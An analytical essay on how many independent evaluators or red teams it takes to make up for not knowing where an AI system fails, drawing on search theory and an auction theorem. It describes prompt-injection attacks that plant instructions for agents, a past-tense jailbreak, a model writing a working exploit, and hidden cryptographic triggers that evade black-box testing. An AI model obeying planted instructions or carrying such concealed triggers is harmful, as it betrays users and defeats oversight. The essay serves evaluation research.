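# Can more independent evaluators make up for not knowing how an AI system fails?

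## Failures, evaluators and what an auditor may not know

Before a company releases a large language model, several teams from inside and outside the company often search it for failures. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with an automated attacker that used prompt injection. The attacker planted instructions in material that an AI agent would read, to get the agent to obey them instead of the user. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model resisted 99.79% of these attacks. Gray Swan, an outside company that builds tools for attacking AI systems, used 1,810 attacks from its own arena and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed at least once 8.5% of the time. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, instead describes how the model found an unknown flaw in a widely deployed database system and wrote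 a working exploit for it.

The two prompt-injection figures are closer than they look. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. Gray Swan's figure is still higher, but the two teams used different attacks, so the comparison doesn't show whose search was better. Neither figure shows where the remaining weaknesses lie. OpenAI cautions that a test without failures does not establish how the model will behave in other settings.

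An auditor is whoever has to reach a conclusion about the system, and an auditor in this position can bring in more evaluators. An evaluator is a person, team or AI system that looks for failures or judges outputs, and a red team is an evaluator that searches adversarially. How much additional evaluators can make up for what the auditor does not know about the failures depends on which knowledge is missing, what the evaluators have to do, and in what sense they are independent.

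### Where, how often and how badly a system fails

A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system goes wrong, and many different inputs may trigger it. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give an example from GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. Red teamers testing the model's speech found that it would sometimes imitate the user's voice without being asked. The failure distribution describes how failures are spread over the possible inputs, how often they occur in use and how severe they are. Their frequency depends on the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs that the system receives in real use.

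An auditor may therefore not know where a system fails, how often or how badly, and knowing one of these does not reveal the others. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot answers 100,000 questions a month and has two failure modes. It gives the wrong opening hours for public holidays, which makes 1,000 answers wrong. It also approves a dangerous combination of drugs whenever the customer uses an old brand name for one of them, which makes 10 answers wrong. An auditor who knows only the overall failure rate, 1.01%, does not know that brand names matter, and repairing the dangerous fault would lower the rate only to 1.00%. An auditor who knows about the brand name can reproduce the fault at will, but cannot tell whether ten or a thousand customers a month type the old name. An auditor who has read a hospital's account of a poisoning knows how severe the failure is, but may not know which words trigger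 it.

In real systems too, knowing how often a model fails doesn't tell an auditor where it fails. *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence* (2026) tests whether models that answer questions about sound recordings base their correct answers on the right sounds. In the worst fifth of sound categories, 22.3% of correct answers failed that test, against 0.8% in the best fifth, a difference that a single average would hide. Learning from data where a model fails is hard, because an auditor who tries many explanations will find some striking pattern by luck. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) guard against this in *Measurement Under Selection* by comparing each proposed pattern with randomly shuffled versions of the same property, then checking the surviving patterns on fresh examples. An auditor also can't assume that a model fails in the same places as another model with the same training. *Identically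 Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that such models can give way to different jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safety training).

Test sets usually contain difficult cases on purpose, and OpenAI warns that error rates on such sets do not represent how often failures occur in ordinary traffic. To get closer to real use, OpenAI simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and graded the misbehaviour by severity. On matched tasks, Astra drew about 53% fewer flags at severity 3 or above than its predecessor. But the inputs came from OpenAI's employees, whose requests differ from the public's.

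An informed auditor knows the failure distribution and uses it to choose tests. In the pharmacy case, that auditor can expose the drug fault with one question. An auditor who samples questions at random from real traffic needs about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding the fault at least once. Extra evaluators would have to make up for this kind of difference.

### Finding a failure and judging an output

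Evaluators do two jobs, and their individual results combine differently in each. One job is to find an input on which the system fails, and only one evaluator has to succeed. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 leading models. They broke every model at least once, and would have done so even if almost all of the attempts had failed.

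In judging, a panel decides whether an existing output is acceptable by voting or averaging scores. In a small example from *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI models each gave 50 answers to open-ended medical questions, and judges from the same four providers scored all 200 answers. GPT-5.5's measured rate of inappropriate confidence ranged from 23% to 30%, depending on which judge the researchers left out. The ranking of the four models stayed the same whichever single judge they dropped, but when GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it rose from third place to second. The panel helped here by diluting the peculiarities of its members, rather than because one member noticed something.

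OpenAI separates the two jobs in its external testing. Its red teams try to defeat particular safeguards, while invited specialists try out the model and assess its capabilities in structured surveys.

Adding independent evaluators reduces errors more when only one needs to succeed than when the majority decides. Suppose five evaluators search for a failure, and each independently misses it with probability 0.3. If one success is enough, the panel misses the failure only when all five do, which happens 0.24% of the time. If five independent judges instead vote on a harmful output, and each wrongly passes it with probability 0.3, the majority is wrong 16.3% of the time. At an individual error rate of 0.6, five searchers still do far better than one, since they all miss the failure only 7.8% of the time. A majority of five judges with that error rate is wrong 68% of the time, which is worse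 than a single judge.

Many disputed claims about panels confuse finding faults with judging them. The claim that "one more weak evaluator can do no harm" is roughly true of a search, where the evaluator only adds time and false reports to check, but it is false of a vote. "The errors will average out" applies to scores, but averaging doesn't help when nobody on the panel has found the fault. Always acting on a single objection doesn't solve the problem either, because it causes many false alarms. If five judges each flag a harmless output 10% of the time and their errors are independent, 41% of harmless outputs will get at least one flag, while under 1% will be flagged by a majority.

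The jobs overlap in one respect, because a search succeeds only if someone recognises the failure. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) objects that the "attack success rate" reported by automated red-teaming tools depends on the program that labels each response as a success or not. Such labels can be wrong, so an evaluator may provoke a failure and still miss it. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, two researchers labelled 1,200 responses by hand to check an automatic judge, and its weighted accuracy was 78.2% on the model where it did worst.

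### Two meanings of independence

An evaluator has organisational independence if the party under audit neither controls nor pays it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) define independence to also require that evaluators can choose methods, interpret results and publish findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. Under this definition, evaluators must also have the means to repeat the tests and continue their work.

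Few outside evaluators of leading AI companies are in that position. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that outside evaluations typically happen at the company's invitation or expense, so the company sets the terms. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators with employee-like privileges, and tensions over publication have already arisen. A public body may also need a developer's permission. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models without certain guardrails.

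Evaluators' errors are statistically independent if one evaluator missing a failure makes it no more likely that another will miss it. An organisation chart cannot show whether this is the case.

In a joint test of AI agents by government bodies, the evaluators were organisationally independent of the developers, but there was little assurance that their errors were independent of one another. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Kenya's researchers contributed new tasks on fraud and phishing, but Adan and colleagues record that Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and the principal testing and analysis. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two AI models served as judges, and human annotators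 then had their verdicts as a reference. A wrong verdict could easily sway annotators in several countries at once. If the common set of scenarios left out some type of fraud, every participant would miss it, and a tenth institute using the same set would share the blind spot.

Conversely, checkers within a single project may lack organisational independence but still make independent errors. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), the principal investigator had fresh sessions of the AI model Fable-5 check the lead analyst's work. They caught real errors, including a false central claim. According to the project's record, however, checkers from one model family share assumptions and may overlook the same violations. The researchers therefore had GLM-5.2, a model from another developer, extract the data again from 5,181 passages. GLM-5.2 was not organisationally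 independent, since it worked for the people whose results it was checking, but there was more reason to expect independent errors from it than from another session of Fable-5. Only a comparison of the checkers' mistakes could establish whether their errors were in fact independent.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, grades evidence by how independent its producer is of the team that builds or operates the system, and adds that this independence "qualifies evidence; it does not make it correct". Organisational independence mainly protects against concealment and pressure. Calculations about panels of evaluators require the evaluators' errors to be independent. For panels that average their scores, a convenient measure of this is the effective number of evaluators, which is how many evaluators with independent errors would produce an equally precise average. Ten judges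 with similar habits may be equivalent to two or three such evaluators. The effective number measures the precision of the average, not the chance of finding a failure.

### The baseline formula

The miss probability, q, is the chance that an evaluator fails to find a given failure that exists. One evaluator misses it with probability q. If errors are independent, a colleague misses it with the same probability q whether or not the first search succeeded, so both miss it with probability q × q. For k evaluators,

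P(all k miss the failure) = q^k.

With q = 0.3 and k = 5, this is about 0.24%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to repeated audits of whether people still understand the research that AI systems produce. If a quarter of such audits would reveal a failure of understanding, each audit misses with probability 0.75, and 17 audits have a 99% chance of revealing at least one failure.

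In this simple formula, better knowledge of the failures lowers q, and a larger panel raises k. When q is 0.3, doubling the panel helps as much as lowering q to 0.09. A few more evaluators can therefore substitute for knowledge as long as each of them is fairly good. At q = 0.9, a panel of five still misses the failure 59% of the time, and it takes 44 evaluators to bring that figure below 1%. An auditor who does not know how a system fails will seldom know whether q is low or high.

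The result also covers only a single given failure. If a system had 100 failures, each with q = 0.3, and the misses were also independent across failures, the chance that at least one failure would be missed by all five evaluators would be about 22%.

The formula assumes that q is the same for every failure, that misses are independent, and that every failure can be found. In practice some failures are much harder to find than others. The difficulty function gives the chance that a randomly chosen evaluator misses each failure. The formula treats this chance as constant, but attack data suggest that it varies. VentureBeat reports that Gray Swan's attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If attempts were independent and each had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have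 been about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Targets of unequal difficulty would produce this kind of shortfall, although repeated attempts by one attacking system are not separate evaluators.

Dependence between evaluators can do similar damage. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) includes a case with two auditors who each have a 30% chance of missing a failure. The chance that both miss it is 9% if their errors are independent and 30% if they are perfectly correlated.

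If every evaluator is certain to miss some failure, then q = 1 and q^k = 1 for any k, so adding evaluators doesn't help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research for policymakers, says that tests before release cannot anticipate every failure mode. For example, researchers have got past safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense. It also warns that the risk may still be high when a red team finds none, because bugs frequently evade detection, particularly when the team has limited access or resources. The red team's composition, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the results, including which risks the team covers.

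In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six early red-teaming exercises and saw that a team's composition affected which risks it explored. Crowds with little time kept to areas where harmful outputs came easily, and may have left harder areas entirely untested. Specialists chose other risks and explored them in more detail. Adding a hundred people to such a crowd would increase k for the easy failures but leave q close to 1 for the rest.

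## How many uninformed evaluators match one who knows where failures lie

A simple search model shows exactly how many evaluators it takes to match one who knows where failures tend to lie.

Suppose the inputs that a system may receive are divided into 1,000 cells, for example by topic, language and style of request. One cell contains a failure, and testing that cell always reveals it. Each evaluator has time to test 50 cells. An informed auditor knows how likely each cell is to contain the failure and tests the 50 likeliest. An uninformed evaluator picks 50 cells at random, which gives a 5% chance of including the failing cell, wherever it is. In the baseline formula, every uninformed evaluator therefore has q = 0.95. Their misses are independent because each evaluator makes a separate random draw.

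### The value of knowledge as concentration

Suppose the likeliest 50 cells together hold 80% of the probability. The informed auditor then finds the failure 80% of the time. A panel of n uninformed evaluators finds it with probability 1 − 0.95^n, so the panel catches up when 0.95^n falls to 0.20:

n = ln 0.20 / ln 0.95 ≈ 31.4

It therefore takes 32 evaluators, because evaluators who draw separately will often test the same cell. If they divide the cells so that nobody repeats a test, each adds a full 5 percentage points, and 16 are enough. The same calculation for other concentrations gives the following numbers.

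| Probability held by the likeliest 50 cells | Evaluators needed if they choose at random | Evaluators needed if they divide the cells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% (all cells equally likely) | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 7 | 6 |
| 50% | 14 | 10 |
| 80% | 32 | 16 |
| 95% | 59 | 19 |

Knowing where failures lie helps more when they are more concentrated. When all cells are equally likely to contain a failure, one uninformed evaluator does as well as the informed auditor. If uninformed evaluators divide the cells among themselves, the number needed to match the auditor is the share of failure probability in the auditor's 50 cells divided by 5%, the share in an average set of 50. If the auditor's cells hold 80% of the probability, it takes 16 evaluators.

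The panel that chooses cells at random needs more and more evaluators as the concentration approaches 100%. It takes 90 to match an informed auditor who succeeds 99% of the time, and no number can match one who is certain to succeed. If the evaluators instead divide the cells among themselves, 20 are enough to test every cell.

The number of uninformed evaluators needed to match one informed auditor also depends on how many cells the failure could be in. If there are 10,000 cells instead of 1,000, and there is still an 80% chance that the failure is in one of the likeliest 50, an uninformed evaluator succeeds only 0.5% of the time. Matching the informed auditor then takes 322 evaluators who choose cells at random, or 160 who divide the cells among themselves. The pharmacy chatbot's drug fault is an extreme case. No fixed number of additional evaluators makes up for the missing knowledge in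 all these cases, although in a well-known theorem about auctions one extra participant is enough.

An uninformed auditor can't tell which row of the table applies, because the concentration of failures is part of the distribution they don't know. Someone who hires seven evaluators because failures seem widely scattered gets a 30% chance of success, and would not learn from the table that an informed colleague could have had 80%.

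### Random choice and divided work

Instead of choosing uniformly at random, uninformed evaluators could, for example, favour topics that have caused trouble in other systems or start with the shortest requests. If they all follow the same rule and draw at random independently, a short counting argument proves that uniform choice gives the best worst-case result.

Under any such rule, an evaluator tests each of the 1,000 cells with some probability. These probabilities add up to 50, the number of cells the evaluator tests, so they average 5%. Unless they are all exactly 5%, at least one cell has a lower probability, and if the failure lies there, n evaluators find it with a probability below 1 − 0.95^n. Uniform choice achieves exactly 1 − 0.95^n for every cell, so no other common rule protects better against an unlucky location.

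Dividing the cells does better because the evaluators no longer follow the same rule. Ten evaluators who choose at random find the failure 40.1% of the time, and ten who divide the cells find it 50% of the time. With twenty, the figures are 64.2% and 100%. A variant of the counting argument shows that no arrangement can have a better worst case than dividing the cells, since n evaluators can run only 50n tests. With fewer than 20 evaluators, though, they should shuffle the cells before dividing them. If ten evaluators always take the first 500 cells on a fixed list, they will never find a failure in cell 700.

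Informed evaluators also need to divide the likely cells among themselves. Ten who each test the same 50 cells succeed 80% of the time, as often as one of them would alone. If they instead divide the 500 most likely cells, they succeed 89.5% of the time, assuming the cells outside the top 50 are all equally likely.

### A list that may be wrong

Real auditors usually have partial knowledge of where failures lie. They might have a list of 50 suspicious cells compiled from an earlier version of the system, although even models with the same training can fail in different places. Suppose the auditor gives this list a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, there is an 80% chance that the failure is in one of the listed cells, and if it is wrong, the failure is outside the list.

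Ten evaluators who all test the cells on the list succeed 40% of the time, because 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the last nine add nothing. Ten who ignore the list and choose at random succeed 40.1% of the time. These figures are almost identical, but a mixed panel beats both by a wide margin. With one evaluator on the list and nine choosing at random, the panel fails only if the list misses the failure and so do all nine:

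1 − 0.6 × 0.95^9 ≈ 62.2%

If the list is wrong, the mixed panel still succeeds 37.0% of the time, while a panel that relies entirely on the list is certain to fail. If the list is right, the mixed panel succeeds 87.4% of the time. Its overall chance of success rises to 68.4% if the nine stay off the list and divide the other 950 cells among themselves.

One evaluator with this unreliable list matches about ten without it. With a fully reliable list, one evaluator matched 32, so doubt about the list removes about two thirds of its value, measured in evaluators. Assigning one evaluator to even a poor list is still worthwhile, because its 50 cells have more than the average 5% chance of containing the failure as long as the list has more than a 6.25% chance of being right. A second evaluator on the same 50 cells adds nothing, however reliable the list is, because in this model one test of a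 cell settles whether the failure is there.

### Searching without coordination

To divide the cells, evaluators must agree on who tests what, and they may be unable or unwilling to do so. Companies may keep their methods secret, or an auditor may want teams that don't influence one another. Search theorists have measured how much less efficient a search is when the searchers don't coordinate.

*Parallel exhaustive search without coordination* (Fraigniaud, Korman and Rodeh, 2016) models a search for a treasure hidden in one of an endless row of boxes. The boxes are ordered by how important it is to find the treasure if it is there. In an audit, they might be kinds of failure ordered by severity. An adversary chooses where to put the treasure, and each searcher opens one box at a time. A single searcher would open the boxes in order. If k searchers coordinate, they can divide the boxes among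 themselves and find the treasure k times as fast.

Searchers who don't coordinate all run the same procedure and differ only in their random choices. The best speed-up they can guarantee over a single searcher is

(k/4)(1 + 1/k)²

The speed-up is 9/8 for two searchers, so the second saves only a ninth of the time. For three searchers it is 4/3. For a large number of searchers k, the speed-up is close to k/4, so the team takes about four times as long as a coordinated one.

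The procedure that achieves this works in phases. In phase t, each searcher opens two boxes, chosen at random from those among the first t(k + 1) that it has not opened yet. With two searchers, for example, each opens two of the first three boxes, then two of the four it has left among the first six, and so on. Each searcher therefore always leaves some boxes unopened and relies on the other to open them.

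A coordinated team of k searchers would reach box number x after each had opened about x/k boxes. In a large team without coordination, each searcher opens about 2x/k boxes before box x comes within range, and then about 2x/k more, on average, before one of them opens it. The total is about 4x/k, four times as many as with coordination.

Searching without coordination loses somewhat less speed when the treasure is placed at random than when an adversary places it. In *Parallel Linear Search with no Coordination for a Randomly Placed Treasure* (2016), the treasure is equally likely to be in any of a large, finite number of boxes, which still have an order of importance. The best speed-up for k searchers is then k(k + 1)/(3k − 1), which is 6/5 for two searchers and 3/2 for three.

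| Searchers | Speed-up with coordination | Without coordination, adversarial placement | Without coordination, random placement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.03 | 3.79 |
| 100 | 100 | 25.5 | 33.8 |

These results measure the time until someone finds the treasure, whereas the 1,000-cell example gives the chance of success for a fixed number of tests. Both show the same waste from duplicated work, but in the 1,000-cell example the waste is small for a small panel (seven evaluators instead of six) and grows with the number of evaluators.

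#### What a known prior adds

The searchers may also know something about where the treasure is likely to be. The probabilities that they assign to the boxes before the search are called the prior. Korman and Rodeh (2018), in *Parallel Search with no Coordination*, compared teams that know the exact prior with teams that know only which boxes are likelier than others. A team with only the ranking can use the procedure described above, taking the boxes in order of likelihood. Its expected time is at most

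10 + 4(1 − 1/(k + 1))² × T,

where T is the expected time of the best coordinated team. Apart from the additional ten steps, that is 1.8 times as long for two searchers and 3.3 times as long for ten. Fraigniaud, Korman and Rodeh (2019), in *Parallel Bayesian search with no coordination*, proved that no uncoordinated procedure can guarantee a better ratio from the ranking alone.

Knowing the exact prior can cut this slowdown roughly in half. If all boxes are equally likely, the best uncoordinated procedure is for each searcher to open the boxes in an independent random order. Ten evaluators would need about 91 tests each, on average, to find a failure among 1,000 cells this way, while a coordinated team of ten would need about 50 each. Korman and Rodeh also analyzed priors in which the probability of box x is proportional to 1/x^b, with b between 0 and 1. Under these priors, a large uncoordinated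 team takes about 2 + b times as long as a coordinated one.

A single auditor, or a coordinated team, only needs to know how the areas rank by likelihood to search them in the best order. Uncoordinated searchers need the exact probabilities because they have to decide how often to try the less likely areas. Suppose a failure in a bank's chatbot concerns loans with probability 1/2, cards with probability 1/3 and savings with probability 1/6, and two evaluators can each check one area a day. If they agree that one will check loans and the other cards, they find the failure on the first day 83.3% of the time. If both check the most likely area, they find it 50% of the time. Under Korman and Rodeh's best common rule, each chooses loans with probability 0.6 and cards with probability 0.4, and they find it 63.3% of the time.

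These probabilities make visits to loans and cards equally useful. A visit to loans is useful if the failure is there and the other evaluator has gone elsewhere, which has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. For cards, the probability is 1/3 × 0.6, which is also 0.2. For savings, it is only 1/6, even though the other evaluator never goes there on the first day, so neither should start with it. If both evaluators keep following the best rule on later days, they take 1.46 days on average to find the failure, compared with 1.67 for one evaluator working alone and 1.17 for a coordinated pair.

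The same mathematics gives the best rule for ten evaluators who all follow the same one and share a reliable list of 50 cells, assuming equal probabilities within the list and equal probabilities outside it. Each should spend about 20 tests on the list and 30 elsewhere, which raises their success rate to 85.0%, from 80% if they all test the whole list. With the unreliable list, each should spend about 14 tests on it and 36 elsewhere, for a success rate of 57.7%. The mixed panel does better, at 62.2%, and the only coordination it needs is for one evaluator to take the list while the others don't.

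#### Paying evaluators to spread out

Collet and Korman (2018), in *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage*, studied a single round of this kind of search, in which each player picks one site. Each site has a value, and the group's coverage is the total value of the sites that at least one player visits. Players who all follow the best common rule always achieve more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the coverage that full coordination would allow. Twenty evaluators who choose at random among 1,000 equally likely cells achieve 64.2% of the coverage they could get by dividing the cells, which is close to that minimum.

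Collet and Korman were mainly interested in players who care about their own rewards. They found that such players achieve the best coverage any common rule can achieve if a sole finder receives the full value of a site and players who arrive at the same site receive nothing. Among the payment schemes they studied, which depend on a site's value and its number of visitors, no other does this for all possible values.

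In the bank example, if both evaluators can earn the full reward, both choose loans and they find the failure half the time. If they split the reward when both find the failure, each chooses loans 80% of the time and they succeed 60% of the time. Paying an evaluator only for finding the failure alone raises the success rate to 63.3%, the highest possible without coordination. This is only a small improvement over splitting, and the model assumes that one visit is enough to find any failure that is there. An auditor who doesn't pay for duplicate reports may also receive fewer of them, which would make findings harder to confirm.

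#### When searchers drop out

Uncoordinated search tolerates dropouts better than a fixed division of work. If one searcher in a coordinated team drops out unnoticed, nobody opens that person's boxes, and the team may never find the treasure. In an uncoordinated team, no box depends on one particular person. Korman and Rodeh point out that a team of k searchers who expect up to f dropouts can run the procedure designed for k − f searchers. If fewer drop out, the extra searchers can only speed up the search. For ten searchers with an adversarially placed treasure, planning for two dropouts lowers the guaranteed speed-up from 3.03 to 2.53.

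This does not make random choice better overall. Suppose twenty evaluators divide the 1,000 cells equally and five of them drop out. The other fifteen still find a randomly placed failure 75% of the time, against 53.7% for fifteen evaluators who choose their cells at random. The divided panel does badly only if the failure is in one of the 250 abandoned cells, where it cannot find it, and it may then report that it searched every cell when it did not. An auditor who can check who has finished should therefore divide the work and reassign any unfinished cells.

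The procedures also assume that searchers know roughly how many colleagues they have, except when all boxes are equally likely. Evaluators in separate companies may not know even the rough number.

### Learning from earlier tests

The evaluators considered so far learn only whether each test found the failure. A skilled red team is adaptive, meaning it uses the system's earlier answers to choose its next input. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) proved that for some systems, adapting doesn't help a black-box evaluator, who sees only inputs and outputs. The evaluator's task is to estimate the system's risk in use, defined as its average loss on a scale from 0 to 1.

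In the worst case, an adaptive evaluator who makes at most m tests has an expected error of at least

(εL/4)(1 − mε)

Here ε is the chance that a test input triggers the failure, and L is the difference in average loss between inputs that trigger it and inputs that don't.

The proof constructs a set of triggers without any pattern. A hash function assigns every possible input a seemingly random number between 0 and 1, and inputs with a number below ε are triggers. On all other inputs, the unsafe system behaves exactly like a safe one. Srivastava chooses the hash function at random from a family in which the numbers of any m inputs are independent of one another. The evaluator therefore learns nothing about the next input from earlier answers, and every new test hits a trigger with probability ε, however the evaluator picks it. The chance of at least one hit in m tests is at most mε. If there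 is no hit, the evaluator has seen the same answers a safe system would have given and can't tell whether the system is safe.

With ε = 0.001 and L = 1, the unsafe system has an average risk of 0.1%. After 100 tests, the expected error is at least 0.0225 percentage points under the theorem, a little under a quarter of that risk. This bound shrinks with more tests and reaches zero at 1,000, after which the theorem sets no minimum error. For tests drawn at random, Srivastava calculates that the first hit takes 1,000 tests on average and that 2,996 tests give a 95% chance of a hit. Running that many takes 60 evaluators with 50 tests each, close to the 59 in the table for the 1,000-cell example.

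The theorem also applies to panels, since evaluators who share every answer amount to one adaptive evaluator with more tests. When triggers have no pattern, more evaluators help only by adding tests, and their experience and different ways of thinking make no difference.

The error can be larger when triggers are rare in testing but common in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that is tested almost entirely without snow and then sold to someone in a snowy region. If an evaluator only samples the test conditions at random, the expected error is at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m, where δ is the frequency of triggers in use. If snow makes up 0.1% of the test conditions and half of the driving in use, and L = 1, the expected error after 100 tests is at least 11 percentage points. But an evaluator who can choose the conditions, and thinks of snow, can test the car in snow.

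To get a similar gap against adaptive evaluators, Srivastava needs triggers that whoever controls the conditions of use can produce with a secret key, but that the evaluator cannot produce in any feasible amount of time. This result depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and it fails if the evaluator can compute the function that the system uses to recognise a trigger. The result describes deliberate sabotage better than an accidental flaw.

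Srivastava states that these are worst cases and that the theorems do not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. The paper leaves open whether adaptive testing beats random sampling on more typical systems. An extension to systems whose behaviour leaks some information about the triggers doesn't settle the question, because the bound derived in its proof falls to zero in the case where it should reproduce the original theorem.

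Ordinary failures probably leave clues. If a model gives dangerous advice when a request is in the past tense, an evaluator would naturally try other past-tense requests next. The 1,000-cell example shows how much such a clue could help. Suppose the cells form 20 groups of 50, all cells are equally likely to contain the failure, and any test in the failing group produces a slightly odd answer. An evaluator can test one cell per group until an odd answer appears, then spend the remaining tests in that group. This finds the failure 81% of the time with the same 50 tests. One evaluator who started without knowing where the failure was would then do as well as 32 who choose at random and ignore the odd answers.

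## The auction theorem that trades knowledge for one more bidder

In the 1,000-cell search, it took 32 uninformed evaluators to match one informed auditor, and that number varied with how concentrated the failures were. In auction theory, a single extra bidder can make up for a seller's missing knowledge across a wide range of distributions. *Auctions Versus Negotiations* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1996) compares two sellers of one item, such as a company. One seller knows the distribution of what bidders are willing to pay and designs the most profitable way to sell to n of them. The other doesn't know the distribution and runs a plain auction, but attracts n + 1 bidders. On average, the second seller earns at least as much as the first.

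In a plain auction, the price rises until one bidder is left, and the seller must accept the final bid. The winner therefore pays roughly what the item is worth to the strongest rival. The informed seller does best by running the same auction with a reserve price, a minimum below which the seller keeps the item, and needs the distribution only to set that minimum.

### What the theorem assumes

In the simplest version, each bidder knows what the item is worth to them (their value), and the values come independently from one distribution. Bidders and seller care only about average gains and losses. Every bidder must also be "serious", which means valuing the item at least as highly as the seller does. The last assumption is that the distribution is regular, and it concerns the marginal revenue of a bidder with value v:

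MR(v) = v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v)

Here F(v) is the probability that a bidder's value is at most v, and f(v) is the density of values at v. Suppose a seller facing one bidder lowers the price from v to slightly less. A sale becomes slightly more likely, but the seller earns less whenever the bidder would have paid v. Marginal revenue, MR(v), is the net gain per unit of additional sale probability. A distribution is regular if MR(v) never falls as v rises.

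The regularity assumption matters a great deal. Suppose a bidder has a 10% chance of valuing an item at about $10 and otherwise finds it almost worthless, with hardly any values in between. This distribution is irregular because marginal revenue is about zero for the lowest values, then steeply negative in the gap, where cutting the price from $10 to $5 gives up money and wins almost no new buyers. An informed seller asks a single bidder for $10 and earns $1 on average. A plain auction with two bidders earns about $0.10, since the price reaches $10 only if both want the item. The auction needs six bidders to earn more than $1. If the chance is 1% and the high value is $100, it needs 16, and the number keeps growing as interested bidders become rarer.

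### The uniform case

If bidders' values are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, a bidder with value v has marginal revenue 2v − 1. The distribution is regular, and the best reserve price is 1/2, where marginal revenue is zero.

With one bidder, the informed seller asks for 1/2, sells half the time and earns 1/4 on average. In a plain auction with two bidders, the price is the lower of the two values, which averages 1/3. The extra bidder doesn't always raise the seller's revenue. Bulow and Klemperer point out that when the first bidder's value is above 1/2, the seller earns 1/2 with the reserve price and an average of 11/24 in the plain auction. When it is below 1/2, the seller earns nothing with the reserve price and an average of 5/24 in the plain auction, a gain that outweighs the 1/24 lost in the first case.

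With two bidders and a reserve price of 1/2, both values are below the reserve a quarter of the time, and the seller earns nothing. Half the time, exactly one value is above the reserve, and that bidder pays 1/2. In the remaining quarter, both values are above it, and the price averages 2/3. The seller's average revenue is therefore 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12, which is less than the 1/2 that an auction without a reserve earns with three bidders.

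| Bidders | Average revenue with the best reserve price | Average revenue without a reserve price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 2 | 5/12 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 17/32 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 49/80 | 3/5 |

Knowing the distribution also becomes less valuable as more bidders join. The reserve price adds 1/4 with one bidder, 1/12 with two and 1/32 with three. With ten bidders it adds less than 0.0001, while an eleventh bidder would add about 0.015.

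### A short proof

Bulow and Klemperer's own proof compares the marginal revenues of the bidders in the two auctions. Kirkegaard's *A short proof of the Bulow-Klemperer auctions vs. negotiations result* (2006) instead uses the best auction among those in which the seller is certain to sell. Lecture notes from Brown University, *The Bulow-Klemperer Theorem* (2025), give a proof along these lines in four steps.

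1. A theorem by the economist Roger Myerson states that an auction's expected revenue equals the expected marginal revenue of the winner, counted as zero if the seller keeps the item. It applies when a bidder with the lowest possible value expects no profit.
2. Suppose the seller has to sell. The best the seller can do is to sell to the bidder with the highest marginal revenue. Because the distribution is regular and the same for everyone, this is the bidder with the highest value, who wins a plain auction anyway. No other auction that always sells can therefore earn more than the plain one.
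3. Now take the informed seller's best auction with n bidders and add one more person. If the item remains unsold, the seller gives it to the newcomer for free. This modified auction always sells, and it earns exactly what the informed seller earned before.
4. The modified auction has n + 1 bidders and always sells. By step 2, a plain auction with the same n + 1 bidders earns at least as much.

In the uniform case with n = 1, the modified auction offers the item to the first bidder for 1/2 and, if that bidder declines, gives it to the second for free. It earns 1/4, while the plain auction with the same two bidders earns 1/3.

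Bidders must be serious because the newcomer has to be willing to take the free item. In the same example, Bulow and Klemperer calculated that the extra bidder must be serious at least 75% of the time to be worth as much as the reserve price. The result also depends on bidders' values having identical distributions. The Brown notes describe one bidder with a very high value among others whose values are close to zero. A plain auction then earns almost nothing, and adding another low-value bidder would hardly change that.

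### When one more bidder is not enough

*The Competition Complexity of Auctions* (Eden, Feldman and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "competition complexity" for the number of extra bidders that a plain auction needs to match the best informed one. This number is 1 for a single item and a regular distribution, but it is usually higher for multiple items.

Bulow and Klemperer showed that a seller with m identical units, each bidder wanting one, can make up for not knowing the distribution of bidders' values by adding m bidders. *Strengthening Bulow-Klemperer-Style Results for Multi-Unit Auctions* (Babaioff, Feng and Luo, 2026) describes a regular distribution for which fewer are not enough. There are ten units and ten bidders. Each bidder's value exceeds v with probability 1/(v + 1) for any v below 29, and nobody's value is above 29. A seller who knows this distribution asks for 29 per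 unit, which each bidder accepts with probability 1/30, and earns 9.67 on average. A plain auction with nine extra bidders earns less than 9.5, so a seller who doesn't know the distribution has to double the number of bidders to be sure of earning as much.

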